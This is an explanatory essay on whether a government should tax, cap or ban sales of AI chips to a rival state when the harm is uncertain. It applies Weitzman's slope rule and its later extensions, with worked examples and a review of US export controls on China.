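# Taxing or capping AI compute when the harm from a rival's capability is uncertain

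## Compute, rival capability and three ways to limit sales

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They buy it as chips or rent it from companies that own data centres, which house thousands of chips. A government that sees another state's AI capability as a threat can try to hold that rival back by limiting how much compute it gets. It can charge for each chip, fix the number that sellers may supply, or ban sales altogether. The United States has applied all three to sales to China since October 2022. Economists have compared charges with fixed quantities since the 1970s, mostly for controlling pollution, and have found that the better choice depends on what the government does not know. For AI chips, nobody has measured how much harm a thousand extra chips would do in a rival's hands, or established whether the next thousand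 would do more.

### AI chips as a point of control

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, first designed them for computer games, which, like AI, require many small calculations at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that AI models mostly multiply grids of numbers, and that a GPU splits this work among many small processing cores. In their comparison, Nvidia's top data-centre chip of 2025 cost almost five times as much as the best ordinary server processors and drew two to three times the power. They also find that the leading GPUs have doubled in speed about every 1.4 years on the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. At that pace, a top chip provides roughly seven times as much compute as one from four years earlier, so a limit on the number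 of chips allows more compute as chips improve. American regulators address this with "total processing performance", a score for how much calculation a chip can do.

Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs its own, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, produces them. The chips also need a special kind of fast memory that is scarce, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The main customers are large technology companies, which fill data centres with them. Everyone else can rent chips, which do the same work as owned ones when training a model. A renter sends its programs and data over a network, pays for the time it uses, and never handles a chip, which may be in another country. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, as the Associated Press reported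 in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard explanation for why governments target chips, when AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people. A chip is a physical object that only one party can hold, so a government can keep it from a particular buyer, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm and pass it on. Officials can measure compute and check the figure, which they must be able to do before they can charge for it or ration it. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The supply chain is also so concentrated that a government has only a handful of companies to watch.

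Sastry and colleagues caution that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and that some specialised systems with dangerous uses need little compute. A limit on compute therefore limits capability only indirectly. Its effect on harm is even less direct, because harm also depends on what the rival does with the capability.

### A harm that the seller does not pay for

In 1987 American intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had new propellers, quieter than any the Soviet Union had built before. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls, recounts that investigators found the Japanese manufacturer Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, breaking rules that the United States and its partners had agreed on. The firms were paid for the machines, but the harm fell on NATO's navies, which now had to track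 submarines they could barely hear.

Economists call this kind of cost an externality. It falls on someone outside the deal, so the buyer and seller ignore it when they agree on a price. In a chip sale to a rival, the seller compares what the buyer will pay with what the chip costs to supply, and leaves out any loss of security. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang at a hearing on 3 December 2026 of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk". The economic argument applies even without such misconduct, because a scrupulous seller that obeyed every law would still sell more chips than is best for the public if the law put no price or limit on the harm.

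Some people doubt that the harm is large. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, reports the view that sales keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers, while controls push China to build its own chips. These effects also fall outside the bargain between buyer and seller. If they are strong enough, selling a chip does less harm than it appears to, and the net harm could even be negative.

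An invented example helps define the terms economists use for such a harm. Let q be the number of identical chips the rival buys, measured in lots of 10,000. (Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about one such lot during 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).) Suppose one more chip does expected harm of (4 + q) thousand dollars, where "expected" means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. This is the marginal harm, and its general form is a + bq.

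"Marginal" means "from one more". Once the rival has 50,000 chips, the next one does $9,000 of harm, although the average chip so far has done only $6,500. Harm is "convex" when each further chip does more harm than the one before. In this example, a chip does $4,000 of harm if the rival has none and $12,000 if it already has 80,000. The harm slope, b, is the rate of that increase, and if it were zero, every chip would do equal harm. "Variance" is the average squared distance of the possible values from their mean, so it is larger when they are more spread out. If the first chip is equally likely to do $2,000 or $6,000 of harm, the mean is $4,000 and the variance, counting in thousands of dollars, is 4. Changing the two possibilities to zero and $8,000 leaves the mean the same but raises the variance to 16.

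### Levy, cap and ban

A levy is a charge on each chip, either a fixed amount or a percentage of its price. The government sets the charge, and buyers and sellers decide how many chips they trade. Under a cap, the government sets the maximum quantity sellers may supply, and the market sets the price. A ban is a cap of zero. Real rules seldom use these names. The United States mostly limits sales through export licences, which permit particular sales, and a policy of refusing nearly every application is effectively a ban.

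Comparing the instruments also requires the gain from trade. Suppose the marginal benefit, meaning what one more chip is worth to its buyer beyond the cost of supplying it, is 20 − q thousand dollars, with q in tens of thousands of chips. The general form is θ − fq, where θ is the strength of demand and f, the benefit slope, is the rate at which the gain shrinks as sales grow. The most eager buyer values a chip at $20,000 more than it costs to supply, and this surplus falls to zero by the 200,000th chip. If sellers compete the price down to cost (a simplification, given Nvidia's position), an unregulated market sells all 200,000.

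The best quantity is the one at which the next chip would do as much harm as good:

θ − fq = a + bq, so q = (θ − a) / (f + b) = (20 − 4) / (1 + 1) = 8.

That is 80,000 chips, where marginal harm and marginal benefit are both $12,000. The government can reach this quantity with either a levy or a cap. If it charges a levy of $12,000 per chip, only people who value a chip at more than $12,000 above cost will buy, so 80,000 chips are sold. If it caps sales at 80,000, buyers bid the price up to $12,000 above cost, and the same people get the chips. The two methods are equivalent at every other quantity too.

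| Cap (chips) | Levy with the same result | Gain from trade | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a ban) | $20,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 30,000 | $17,000 | $555m | $165m | +$390m |
| 80,000 | $12,000 | $1,280m | $640m | +$640m |
| 150,000 | $5,000 | $1,875m | $1,725m | +$150m |
| 200,000 (no limit) | $0 | $2,000m | $2,800m | −$800m |

The same reasoning applies to goods other than chips. Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, derives the result for any good with a public benefit and a private cost. The planner finds the quantity at which marginal benefit equals marginal cost and announces that common value as the price, and producers who care only about profit then choose the same quantity. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) note that economists have repeatedly shown levies and tradable quotas to be equivalent, for pollution and for fisheries, so long as the regulator has full information. Tradability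 matters because a cap matches a levy only if the permitted chips reach the buyers who value them most. If officials allocate the chips on some other basis, part of the gain is lost.

The levy and the cap also differ in who receives the money. At 80,000 chips, the levy raises $960 million for the treasury. Under the cap, the same $960 million is a scarcity rent, the gap between what buyers will pay for the restricted chips and what they cost to supply. It goes to whoever holds the right to sell, unless the government auctions that right. The rival receives the same number of chips either way.

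All this assumes that the government knows the demand for chips. Suppose it sets its rule believing that θ is 20, but θ turns out to be 24. Under the $12,000 levy, sales rise to 120,000 chips. Under the cap, they stay at 80,000, and the premium that buyers pay over cost climbs from $12,000 to $16,000. The government therefore has to guess how many chips will be sold under a levy, or what the restriction will cost under a cap. A rule that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1974 uses the two slopes, b and f, to determine which mistake is less expensive.

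### How much compute, and by what means

How strict to be and which instrument to use are separate decisions. In the table, strictness is a choice of row and the instrument is a choice of column. If one senator wants a levy on chip sales to a rival and another wants a cap, that alone doesn't show which of them is more hawkish. A levy of $17,000 lets through 30,000 chips, while a cap of 150,000 lets through five times as many. The choice between a tax and a ban is mostly about quantity, because a high enough tax also stops every sale.

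Public debate often confuses how strict a limit is with what form it takes. The Congressional Research Service records two kinds of objection to the US government's August 2025 agreement to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the proceeds. Some members of Congress were worried that the administration had approved the chip at all. That concern is about strictness, and it would apply equally to a cap that allowed as many sales. Some former officials objected to the government trading security decisions for revenue, and there was also doubt about whether the deal was legal, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a statute bars fees for export licences. Those objections are to the levy itself, and they would apply even if the charge were high enough to prevent nearly all sales.

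A government may also not have decided how strict it wants to be, and choosing between a levy and a cap cannot settle that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a policy memo on the events of January 2026, criticizes Washington for sending mixed signals about its goals by reopening a route for chip sales to China just as Congress was taking more interest in closing off rented compute.

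American policy towards China has changed on both questions since 2022. In October of that year the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, began to require licences for the most powerful AI chips. Nvidia designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, the bureau extended the controls to those in 2023, and Nvidia then designed the still weaker H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and reversed its decision three months later, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The 15% arrangement followed in August. In January 2026 the government opened the way for sales of a stronger chip, the H200, with a 25% levy, collected as an import tariff, and a cap of half the volume sold to American customers. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that this change could cut the performance gap between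 controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold, a large change in strictness. Nvidia's most advanced chips remained banned. In November 2026 the bureau tightened controls again, with a rule on data centres abroad that rent substantial compute to Chinese companies and new licence requirements for chips going to five further countries, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. That same week Nvidia disclosed that it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in a single quarter and had now stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, but AsiaOne reports that Beijing had itself been restricting imports of the H200 and that about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong.

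## The slope rule for choosing a price or a quantity

When demand for chips is stronger than the government expected, a levy allows too many to be sold and a cap allows too few. In the 80,000-chip example, the best quantity at the higher demand was (24 − 4) / (1 + 1) = 10, or 100,000 chips. Buyers bought 120,000 under the levy and 80,000 under the cap, so each policy was off by 20,000 chips, which cost $40 million. The losses were equal only because harm and benefit had the same slope in that example.

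Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) worked out what happens when the slopes differ. Economists at the time leaned towards prices and, by his account, most other people leaned towards direct limits. He saw little basis for either preference. Setting the right price takes the same information as setting the right quantity. Large companies are free to run their divisions on internal prices but almost never do. Ford and General Motors tried it on a small scale and gave it up. He argued that any economic advantage of one instrument over the other must come from what the government does not know when it sets the rule.

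An ideal rule would list the right price or quantity for every possible state of demand, and the choice between the two instruments would then not matter. Weitzman considered such rules too expensive to draw up and too hard to understand, so he compared the two simple instructions that governments commonly give, a single price or a single quantity, announced in advance. His model concerns something useful, such as clean air, that firms must pay to produce. *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* (Karp and Traeger, 2018) restates the model for a harmful product, with marginal harm a + bq and marginal benefit θ − fq. This version applies directly to chips.

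### Deriving the rule

The government's best estimate of demand is θ₀. Actual demand is θ₀ + ε, where the shock ε averages zero and has variance σ². The government knows a, b, f and σ² but must set its tax or cap before it learns ε. Buyers and sellers know ε when they trade.

The government sets its policy before the shock arrives and, since the shock averages zero, plans for θ₀. Its best cap is q₀ = (θ₀ − a) / (f + b), and its best levy is the marginal harm at that quantity, a + bq₀.

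- Under the levy, buyers go on buying until the next chip is worth only the levy to them, so sales move by ε/f.
- Under the cap, sales do not move.
- The best quantity is now (θ₀ + ε − a) / (f + b), which means that sales ought to move by ε/(f + b).

Sales move too far under the levy because the charge stays fixed while the harm from each additional chip rises. The excess is ε/f − ε/(f + b) = εb / (f(f + b)). Under the cap, sales do not move, so they fall short by the full ideal change, ε/(f + b).

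The next step is to put a price on a miss. At the best quantity, marginal harm equals marginal benefit. If sales are d units away from it, the two differ by (f + b)d. The loss is the area of the triangle between the two lines, with base d and height (f + b)d, so it equals ½(f + b)d². Putting in the two misses, and using the fact that ε² averages σ², gives:

Expected loss under the levy = σ²b² / (2f²(f + b))

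Expected loss under the cap = σ² / (2(f + b))

The levy's advantage, which Weitzman called Δ, is the cap's loss minus the levy's:

Δ = σ²(f² − b²) / (2f²(f + b)) = σ²(f − b) / (2f²)

Everything in the last expression is positive except possibly f − b. This gives the slope rule: the levy does better if the harm slope is smaller than the benefit slope, and the cap does better if the harm slope is larger.

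### The running example

The following numbers are invented and describe a larger market than before. Quantities are in hundreds of thousands of chips and values are in thousands of dollars per chip, so a loss of 1 in the formulas means $100 million. Expected demand θ₀ is 30 and the benefit slope f is 2. The first chip does $6,000 of harm (a = 6), and the harm slope b is 1. Demand is equally likely to be 6 higher or 6 lower than expected, so σ² is 36.

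The best cap is (30 − 6) / (2 + 1) = 8, or 800,000 chips. The best levy is 6 + 8 = 14, or $14,000 per chip.

| | Strong demand (θ = 36) | Weak demand (θ = 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Best quantity | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Sales under the levy | 1,100,000 | 500,000 |
| Sales under the cap | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Loss under the levy | $150m | $150m |
| Loss under the cap | $600m | $600m |

When demand is strong, the last chip sold under the levy is worth $14,000 to its buyer and does $17,000 of harm. This $3,000 gap falls to zero at the millionth chip, so the 100,000 chips beyond it do an average of $1,500 more harm than good, or $150 million in total. Under the cap, the next chip would be worth $20,000 to its buyer and do $14,000 of harm. This $6,000 gap falls to zero over the 200,000 additional chips that buyers should have had, so the cap loses an average net benefit of $3,000 per chip, or $600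 million in total. The loss under the levy is therefore $450 million smaller, which matches the formula's result of 36 × (2 − 1) / (2 × 4) = 4.5, in hundreds of millions of dollars.

If the harm slope is 4 and everything else stays the same, the best cap drops to 400,000 chips and the best levy rises to $22,000. Under the levy, buyers buy 700,000 chips when demand is strong, though 500,000 would be best, and 100,000 when demand is weak, though 300,000 would be best. The levy now loses $1.2 billion on average and the cap loses $300 million, so the cap is better by $900 million.

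The gain from choosing the better instrument is small compared with the gain from having a sensible limit at all. In the base case, where b equals 1, the expected net gain is $10.05 billion under the levy, $9.6 billion under the cap, $2.7 billion with no limit and zero with a ban. Choosing the right instrument will therefore do little to help a government that has badly misjudged how strict to be.

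### What the formula depends on

The variance σ² measures how badly the government might misjudge demand. If it is zero, the levy and the cap perform equally well. A larger variance increases the advantage of the better instrument but does not change which one is better. In the base case, doubling the shocks from ±6 to ±12 would quadruple the levy's advantage to $1.8 billion.

Chinese demand for American chips has been very hard to predict, even for Nvidia, which sells them. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia's outlook excluded data-centre compute sales to China for the quarter in which it made $2.4 billion of licensed sales there. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company's next forecast also excluded China. Some of this swing probably reflects Beijing's decisions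 more than what Chinese firms would pay, but it is still a demand shock for an American official who has to set a levy or cap in advance.

The benefit slope f helps determine which instrument does better, through f − b, and by how much, through the denominator, because it governs how strongly sales respond to a fixed charge. If each further chip is worth much less to buyers than the one before, f is large, sales hardly move after a shock, and the two instruments give almost the same result. If f is close to zero, a small error in the levy produces a very large change in sales. That could happen with chips if Chinese buyers had a close substitute at a steady price, since a levy set slightly too high would send nearly all of them to it.

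The formula does not include a, the level of harm. If the first chip did $15,000 of harm instead of $6,000, the government should be stricter, with a cap of 500,000 chips or a levy of $20,000, but the levy would still be better by $450 million. Two officials who disagree about how dangerous the rival is can therefore agree on whether to use a cap or a levy, provided they agree on the slopes.

Uncertainty about a drops out of the comparison as well. If a might be 2 or 10, the government will regret its choice either way, but sales don't respond to that surprise under a tax or a cap, so it adds the same expected loss to both. Weitzman's proof requires surprises in harm to be unrelated to surprises in demand.

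### Flat harm and steep harm

The table varies the harm slope and keeps the rest of the example fixed. The government resets its cap and levy to the best values for each slope.

| Harm slope b | Best cap (chips) | Best levy | Levy's expected loss | Cap's expected loss | Better instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $900m | Levy, by $900m |
| 1 | 800,000 | $14,000 | $150m | $600m | Levy, by $450m |
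| 2 | 600,000 | $18,000 | $450m | $450m | Neither |
| 4 | 400,000 | $22,000 | $1,200m | $300m | Cap, by $900m |
| 6 | 300,000 | $24,000 | $2,025m | $225m | Cap, by $1,800m |

When harm is flat, each chip does $6,000 of damage no matter how many the rival already has. A $6,000 levy makes each buyer pay for that damage, so sales settle at the best quantity without the government having to forecast demand. A cap lacks this advantage, because officials would have to guess in advance how many buyers value a chip at more than the harm it does.

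As harm gets steeper, the best quantity depends less on demand, so a fixed cap comes close to perfect while the levy's loss keeps growing. Above a slope of 6, the formula overstates that loss because sales under the levy cannot fall below zero when demand is weak. Weitzman's examples of steepness include the level of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralizes an opponent's offence. He thought it a mistake to "fool around" with prices in such cases. If a rival's compute had a similar threshold, a cap just below it would be the obvious choice.

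With demand as in this example, the levy can outperform the cap by at most $900 million, which happens when harm is flat, but there is no limit on how much the cap can outperform the levy. Weitzman suspected that planners unsure of the slopes would often prefer quantities for this reason, to avoid very bad mistakes.

A government that cares only about the average outcome should use the average harm slope. Suppose it thinks there is a 75% chance that harm is flat and a 25% chance that its slope is 10. The average slope is 2.5, which exceeds the benefit slope of 2, so the cap is better by $225 million, even though harm is probably flat.

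### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation assumes that marginal costs and benefits are straight lines, and that shocks shift those lines without changing their slopes. It also assumes that sellers are competitive, everyone complies, there is only one period, and the government cannot adjust the tax or cap after setting it.

The formula needs marginal harm and marginal benefit to be straight lines only over the range in which sales might vary. Weitzman offered it as a local approximation for small shocks. In the base case, however, sales under the levy range from 500,000 to 1.1 million chips, and it is a strong assumption that marginal harm rises at a constant rate over that whole range. Later economists have tried curved lines. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman 2018) reviews their work and concludes that the direction of the result mostly holds, so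 flatter marginal harm still favours a levy and steeper marginal harm a cap. The exact dollar figures depend more on the lines being straight.

An additive shock raises or lowers the value of every chip by the same amount. A discovery that made each chip more useful would roughly fit that description, but a wave of new Chinese AI companies would not, because it would add buyers at every price, flattening the marginal benefit line. Weitzman's 1974 paper gives a formula for the case where the government is also unsure how strongly sales respond to price, and this extra uncertainty favours the cap. If the response of sales to price in the base case is equally likely to be half or one and a half times what the government expects, the levy's advantage shrinks from $450 million to about $340 million.

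When sellers are competitive, buyers pay the cost of supply plus the levy, so they bear any change in the levy in full. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75% in the second quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, which means a chip it sells for $20,000 costs it about $5,000 to supply. A seller with that margin can absorb part of a levy, and may already be keeping sales below the competitive level.

The derivation also treats all buyers as one, which works for a cap only if they can trade the right to buy. American licences are closer to fixed individual allowances. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each licensed Chinese company was apparently allowed up to 100,000 H200 chips in August 2026. Weitzman showed that a levy performs better relative to fixed allowances as the number of independent buyers rises, because under a levy the chips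 go to the buyers who turn out to value them most.

A government could follow the slope rule correctly, choose a cap, and lose the benefit through the way it hands out licences. Suppose that in the steep case, where b is 4, the market is divided among eight equal buyers, each with an independent shock of ±6. A tradable cap of 400,000 chips still beats the levy, but only by about $110 million, because the eight shocks partly cancel out. If officials instead give each buyer 50,000 chips and forbid resale, the result is $675 million worse than under the levy.

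Under full compliance, every chip that reaches the rival is either taxed or counted towards the cap. American regulators plainly do not believe this happens. They cited the risk of diversion in their November 2026 rule, as Morrison Foerster notes, and the export-control bureau, BIS (2026), presented the rule as a way to stop firms using rented compute to get around existing restrictions. Weitzman observed that a price starts at a disadvantage where officials can easily check whether someone has met a standard but cannot measure the exact amount. Officials must count chips to collect a levy, but a single chip in the wrong place is enough to prove that someone has broken a ban.

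Even with perfect compliance, a cap fixes sales only if buyers want the full amount. They do in the running example, where they would buy 1.2 million chips without restrictions even in the weak-demand case. Real buyers have not always wanted the full amount. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong despite American approvals. When demand falls below the cap, sales fall too, and the formula overstates the cap's loss.

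The single period is a simplification because chips last for years. The rival's capability depends on the chips it has accumulated, so this year's sales also affect how much harm next year's will do. A persistent demand shock can shift expected harm as well as benefit. Karp and Traeger show that this can overturn the slope rule for pollutants that build up.

The remaining assumption is that the government cannot adjust the levy or the cap. If officials could observe demand and reset either one at once, both instruments would reach the best quantity. Weitzman had in mind a gap of five to ten years between revisions. American chip policy has moved much faster. The H20 went from blocked to permitted to subject to a 15% charge within about four months of 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that in late August Nvidia's finance chief said the government had still not published a regulation to put the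 charge into effect.

Frequent revision makes the choice between a price and a quantity matter less, since a wrong levy that lasts six months does less damage than one that lasts six years. It also gives buyers a reason to anticipate the next change. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (Pizer and Prest, 2020) studies quantity limits under which firms can shift their permits between periods, and finds that the choice then depends on what firms expect the government to do next rather than on the slopes. Chips are easy to store, so a buyer who expects a tighter rule can stock up while the present levy lasts. Sales would then jump even though the chips had become no more useful.

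The rule also requires the government to know both slopes, at least on average, and to aim only to maximize the average outcome. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, which reuses Weitzman's title, objects that real regulators often know much less and can use more instruments than one price or one quantity. Kang's regulator knows how the cost of cutting back might vary, but it knows only the average harm per unit, not whether harm tends to be high when demand is high. It can charge any schedule of payments, and it judges each schedule by the worst result consistent with what it knows.

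The best policy for that regulator is a fixed quantity limit, even though Kang assumes that harm is flat, the case in which Weitzman's formula most favours a levy. Under any rule that lets sales vary, the harm could be concentrated exactly when sales are highest. With chips, the worry would be that the rival's demand surged because it had found a dangerous use for them. Kang limits the result to regulators who have little information and want the best guarantee, so a government willing to rely on average outcomes need not follow it.

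## When uncertainty about the harm changes the choice

Kang's regulator chooses a fixed quantity because it knows so little about the harm. But for a government that judges policies by their average outcome, uncertainty about the level of harm doesn't affect the choice between a tax and a cap, as long as harm and demand are unrelated. Adar and Griffin (1976) proved this for taxes, fixed standards and auctioned permits in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*.

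To prove this, let marginal harm be a + η + bq, where the surprise η averages zero. The surprise adds ηq to total harm.

- Under a cap, q stays at q₀, so the average addition is q₀ times the average of η, which is zero.
- Under a levy, q is q₀ + ε/f, so the average addition is the average of ηε divided by f, which is also zero if the two surprises are unrelated.

Suppose demand in the running example is as expected, but the first chip turns out to do $10,000 of harm instead of $6,000. The best quantity falls from 800,000 chips to 667,000. Buyers take 800,000 under both the $14,000 levy and the cap, so the mistake costs $267 million either way.

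### Demand that rises with the danger

In 1974, Weitzman gave only a footnote to the case in which uncertainty about the harm from pollution is correlated with uncertainty about the cost of preventing it. Stavins analyzed that case in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (1996), using ozone as an example, which Karp and Traeger retell. Strong sunlight produces more ozone, so firms must spend more to keep it down. It also draws people outdoors, where they breathe the ozone. Ozone therefore does the most harm on the days when it costs the most to prevent, and firms facing a fixed tax will pollute most on those days.

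The average of ηε is the covariance of harm and demand, which is positive when the two surprises tend to go in the same direction. It comes straight off the levy's advantage:

Δ = σ²(f − b) / (2f²) − cov/f

Suppose that, in the base case, each chip does $2,000 more harm than expected when demand is strong and $2,000 less when it is weak. The covariance is then 6 × 2 = 12, and the cap beats the levy by $150 million, whereas before the levy was ahead by $450 million. The best quantity now varies less, from 933,000 chips in strong demand to 667,000 in weak demand. Sales under the levy still vary from 1.1 million to 500,000, so the levy is off by 167,000 chips in each case, while the cap is off by 133,000. The covariance would be the same if the harm surprise were $4,000 but went in the same direction as demand only three times out of four.

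None of this changes how strict the government should be. The best cap is still 800,000 chips and the best levy is still $14,000, so a positive covariance is a reason to choose a cap over a levy, but it doesn't justify selling fewer chips on average.

Harm doesn't have to rise much with demand to remove the levy's advantage over the cap. In the base case, the two instruments perform equally well if harm rises by 25 cents for every dollar that demand rises. Even with flat harm, where the levy's advantage is greatest, 50 cents is enough. Removing the cap's advantage is harder. If the harm slope is 4, harm has to fall by 50 cents for each extra dollar of demand before the levy performs as well as the cap, and if the slope is 6, it has to fall by a full dollar. Stavins likewise concluded that correlation could well reverse a choice of price in favour of quantity, and that the opposite reversal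 was less likely.

Demand for chips is probably highest when AI is most dangerous. If researchers found a way to make AI systems much better at writing software, Chinese companies would pay more for chips, and each chip would also be more useful to anyone trying to break into foreign networks. A state preparing for a conflict might also stock up. In both cases, the levy would let through the most chips when they could do the most harm.

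On the other side, the known buyers of licensed chips in 2026 were mostly large internet companies, whose orders presumably depend on how many customers they have and what their competitors are building. Growth in China's online advertising, for example, has no obvious bearing on American security. Beijing's import restrictions could even make the covariance negative. If the Chinese government tells companies to stop buying American chips when relations are at their worst, sales fall just as the harm from each chip rises. A covariance of −12 would raise the levy's lead to $1.05 billion.

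No one seems to have estimated this covariance for chips, and there is little evidence elsewhere. Pizer and Prest wrote in 2016 that such correlation had "never been demonstrated to be relevant in practice". For chips, the covariance probably depends on the period. Over a few months, politics and order books seem to drive most of the swings in sales, and they could make the covariance positive or negative. Over several years, progress in AI should matter more, and it makes chips both more valuable and more dangerous.

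Shortle and Horan (2021) point out in *The Song Remains Not the Same* that correlation can also work through the slopes. A discovery may make a rival's millionth chip much more dangerous without changing the danger from its thousandth. Suppose strong demand leaves the harm from the first chip unchanged but raises the harm slope from 1 to 1.25, and weak demand lowers the slope to 0.75. At 800,000 chips, this shifts marginal harm by the same $2,000 as before and costs the levy about the same $600 million.

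### Chips that stay in use for years

Karp and Traeger found a reason why harm and demand move together that doesn't depend on a coincidence like the weather. It applies whenever the harmful thing accumulates and demand shocks last. They studied carbon dioxide, with changes in technology as the shocks.

An invention that makes it cheaper to cut emissions this year will also make it cheaper next year and the year after. Future emissions will therefore be lower than the government expected, and so will the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. If damage is convex, a tonne emitted today, which will still be there in thirty years, then does less harm than it would have done in a dirtier future. The shock has shifted the benefit of emitting and the harm from emitting in the same direction. Writing φ for the shift in marginal harm per dollar of shift in marginal benefit, they show that a tax wins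 only if

b/f < 1 − 2φ

This is the covariance formula again, with the covariance equal to φσ². Here b is the slope of lifetime harm, which is steeper than the slope of one year's harm because each unit keeps doing damage in later years.

The effect can be large. In their main calibration, the slope of yearly climate damage is only about one twenty-thousandth of the slope of the cost of cutting emissions, so the plain slope rule would favor a tax by a very wide margin. They find that a quota still wins if firms adopt less than about 30% of a new technology within five years, and they estimate that firms adopt roughly 30%. When they give the future more weight by lowering the annual discount rate from 1.5% to 0.5%, the quota wins in every case they try. In *Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*, Hoel and Karp (2001) studied the same problem with shocks that last only one period, and concluded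 that key parameters would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 before quotas won. Larry Karp worked on both papers, and much of the difference in their results comes from whether the shocks last. In *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021) build lasting shocks into a model of two economies that share a pollutant, and there too the shocks matter as much as the slopes.

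The argument carries over to chips because they accumulate. Suppose that, in the base case, chips bought in the first year stay in use for a second. In each year, marginal harm starts at $3,000 and rises with a slope of 1 in the number of chips in use that year. At the end of the first year, the government observes that year's demand and sets the best rule for the second. The table shows the levy's advantage over the cap in the first year, ignoring discounting.

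| Share of a chip's compute that still counts in year two | Share of the demand shock that lasts | Better instrument in year one |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Levy, by $450m |
| All | None | Levy, by $150m |
| All | Half | Cap, by $150m |
| All | All | Cap, by $450m |
| Half | All | Levy, by $75m |

A longer chip life makes lifetime harm steeper, which reduces the levy's lead by $300 million. A lasting demand shock reduces it by another $600 million, because strong demand this year means strong demand next year, when the government will sensibly allow more sales. This year's chips will then work alongside a larger stock than planned, and convex harm makes each of them more dangerous. If each chip did the same harm whatever the size of the stock, the levy would win however long the chips lasted.

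The last row shows how ageing weakens the effect. How fast chips age depends on what causes the harm. If the harm comes from the rival's total compute, a chip counts in full until it breaks or its owner switches it off. If it comes from the rival's position relative to the frontier, chips age quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that leading chips double in speed every 1.4 years, so a chip would keep about 61% of its relative weight after one year. With that figure and a fully lasting shock, the two instruments perform almost equally, with the cap ahead by less than $30 million. But what a rival makes with its chips can outlast them, because trained models and algorithms discovered through experiments don't wear out.

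Slow adoption strengthens the case for a cap. Karp and Traeger point out that when a technology spreads gradually, this year's change is only a fraction of the change to come. Something similar could happen with chips, because companies need time to build data centres and find uses for new AI systems. In the two-year example with chips that last, suppose a $6,000 rise in demand this year means an $18,000 rise next year. The best number of chips to sell this year then doesn't depend on demand, so the cap sets the right number.

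They built their theory for climate policy, but they expect similar problems wherever a regulator cares about a cumulative total and firms know something the regulator doesn't. Chip exports fit that description well. But a lasting shock only lowers the degree of convexity needed for a cap to do better than a tax, and some convexity is still required.

### Revising the rule and recalling the chips

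In the two-year example, the government can correct its rule once a year. More frequent correction favors the levy. Hoel and Karp compare a regulator that fixes a whole path of taxes in advance with one that resets the tax based on how much pollution has built up. When each tax lasts one year, the second regulator prefers a tax to a quota until the harm slope is 13 times the slope at which the first would switch to a quota. When each tax lasts ten years, the factor is only about two. In their model, this flexibility doesn't improve a quota, because the stock of pollution under a quota always follows the plan.

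The tax has an advantage because its errors build up slowly. If it is too low for a month, a few too many chips get through, but the rival's total stock hardly changes, and officials can raise the tax before the error grows. Hoel and Karp show that a tax always does better than a quota if the period between revisions is short enough. They also show that the difference shrinks towards zero as the period gets shorter, since a quota that lasts only a month can't do much damage either. They assume that each shock is over by the next period. For American chip rules, which have changed several times within a year, the result suggests that a tax is slightly better but that the choice matters little.

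If firms can save unused permits for later years, the possibility of policy revisions can favour a cap over a tax. Pizer and Prest illustrate this with the American market in sulphur dioxide permits. From 2004 regulators were debating a stricter rule for 2010, because new evidence had shown greater health benefits from cleaner air. Because firms could save permits, the price rose at once and they cut pollution years before the rule was due. From 2006 regulators reconsidered, courts struck the new rule down, and the price collapsed. A tax would have stayed the same throughout, which would have been worse than the early price rise but better than the later collapse.

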